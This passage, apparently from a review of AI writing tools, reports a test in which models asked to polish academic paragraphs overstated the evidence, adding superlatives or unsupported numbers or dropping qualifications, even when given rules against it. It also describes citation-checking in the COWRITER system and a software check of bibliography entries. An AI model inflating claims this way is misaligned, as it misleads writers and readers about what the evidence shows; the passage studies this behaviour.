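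They also asked both models to make paragraphs "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". All 45 revisions made without the rules overstated the evidence by adding a superlative or an unsupported number or removing a qualification, as did 28 of the 45 made with the rules. The test used only three paragraphs and didn't count added citations, but it shows that a model can follow a rule about evidence in one task and often break a similar one when polishing text.

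*COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a similar approach and guides a writer from first ideas to final review. The system's main agent has instructions to verify citations whenever it reviews a draft. It links each claim to a particular passage instead of a whole document, so the writer can check the wording quickly. The main results of a trial with 14 graduate students concern their engagement and sense of ownership, so the trial is weak evidence about citation errors.

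Jha and colleagues used software rather than a language model to generate every arXiv entry in their own paper's bibliography from the archive's records. The software then checked that each reference led to a real paper with the right title.
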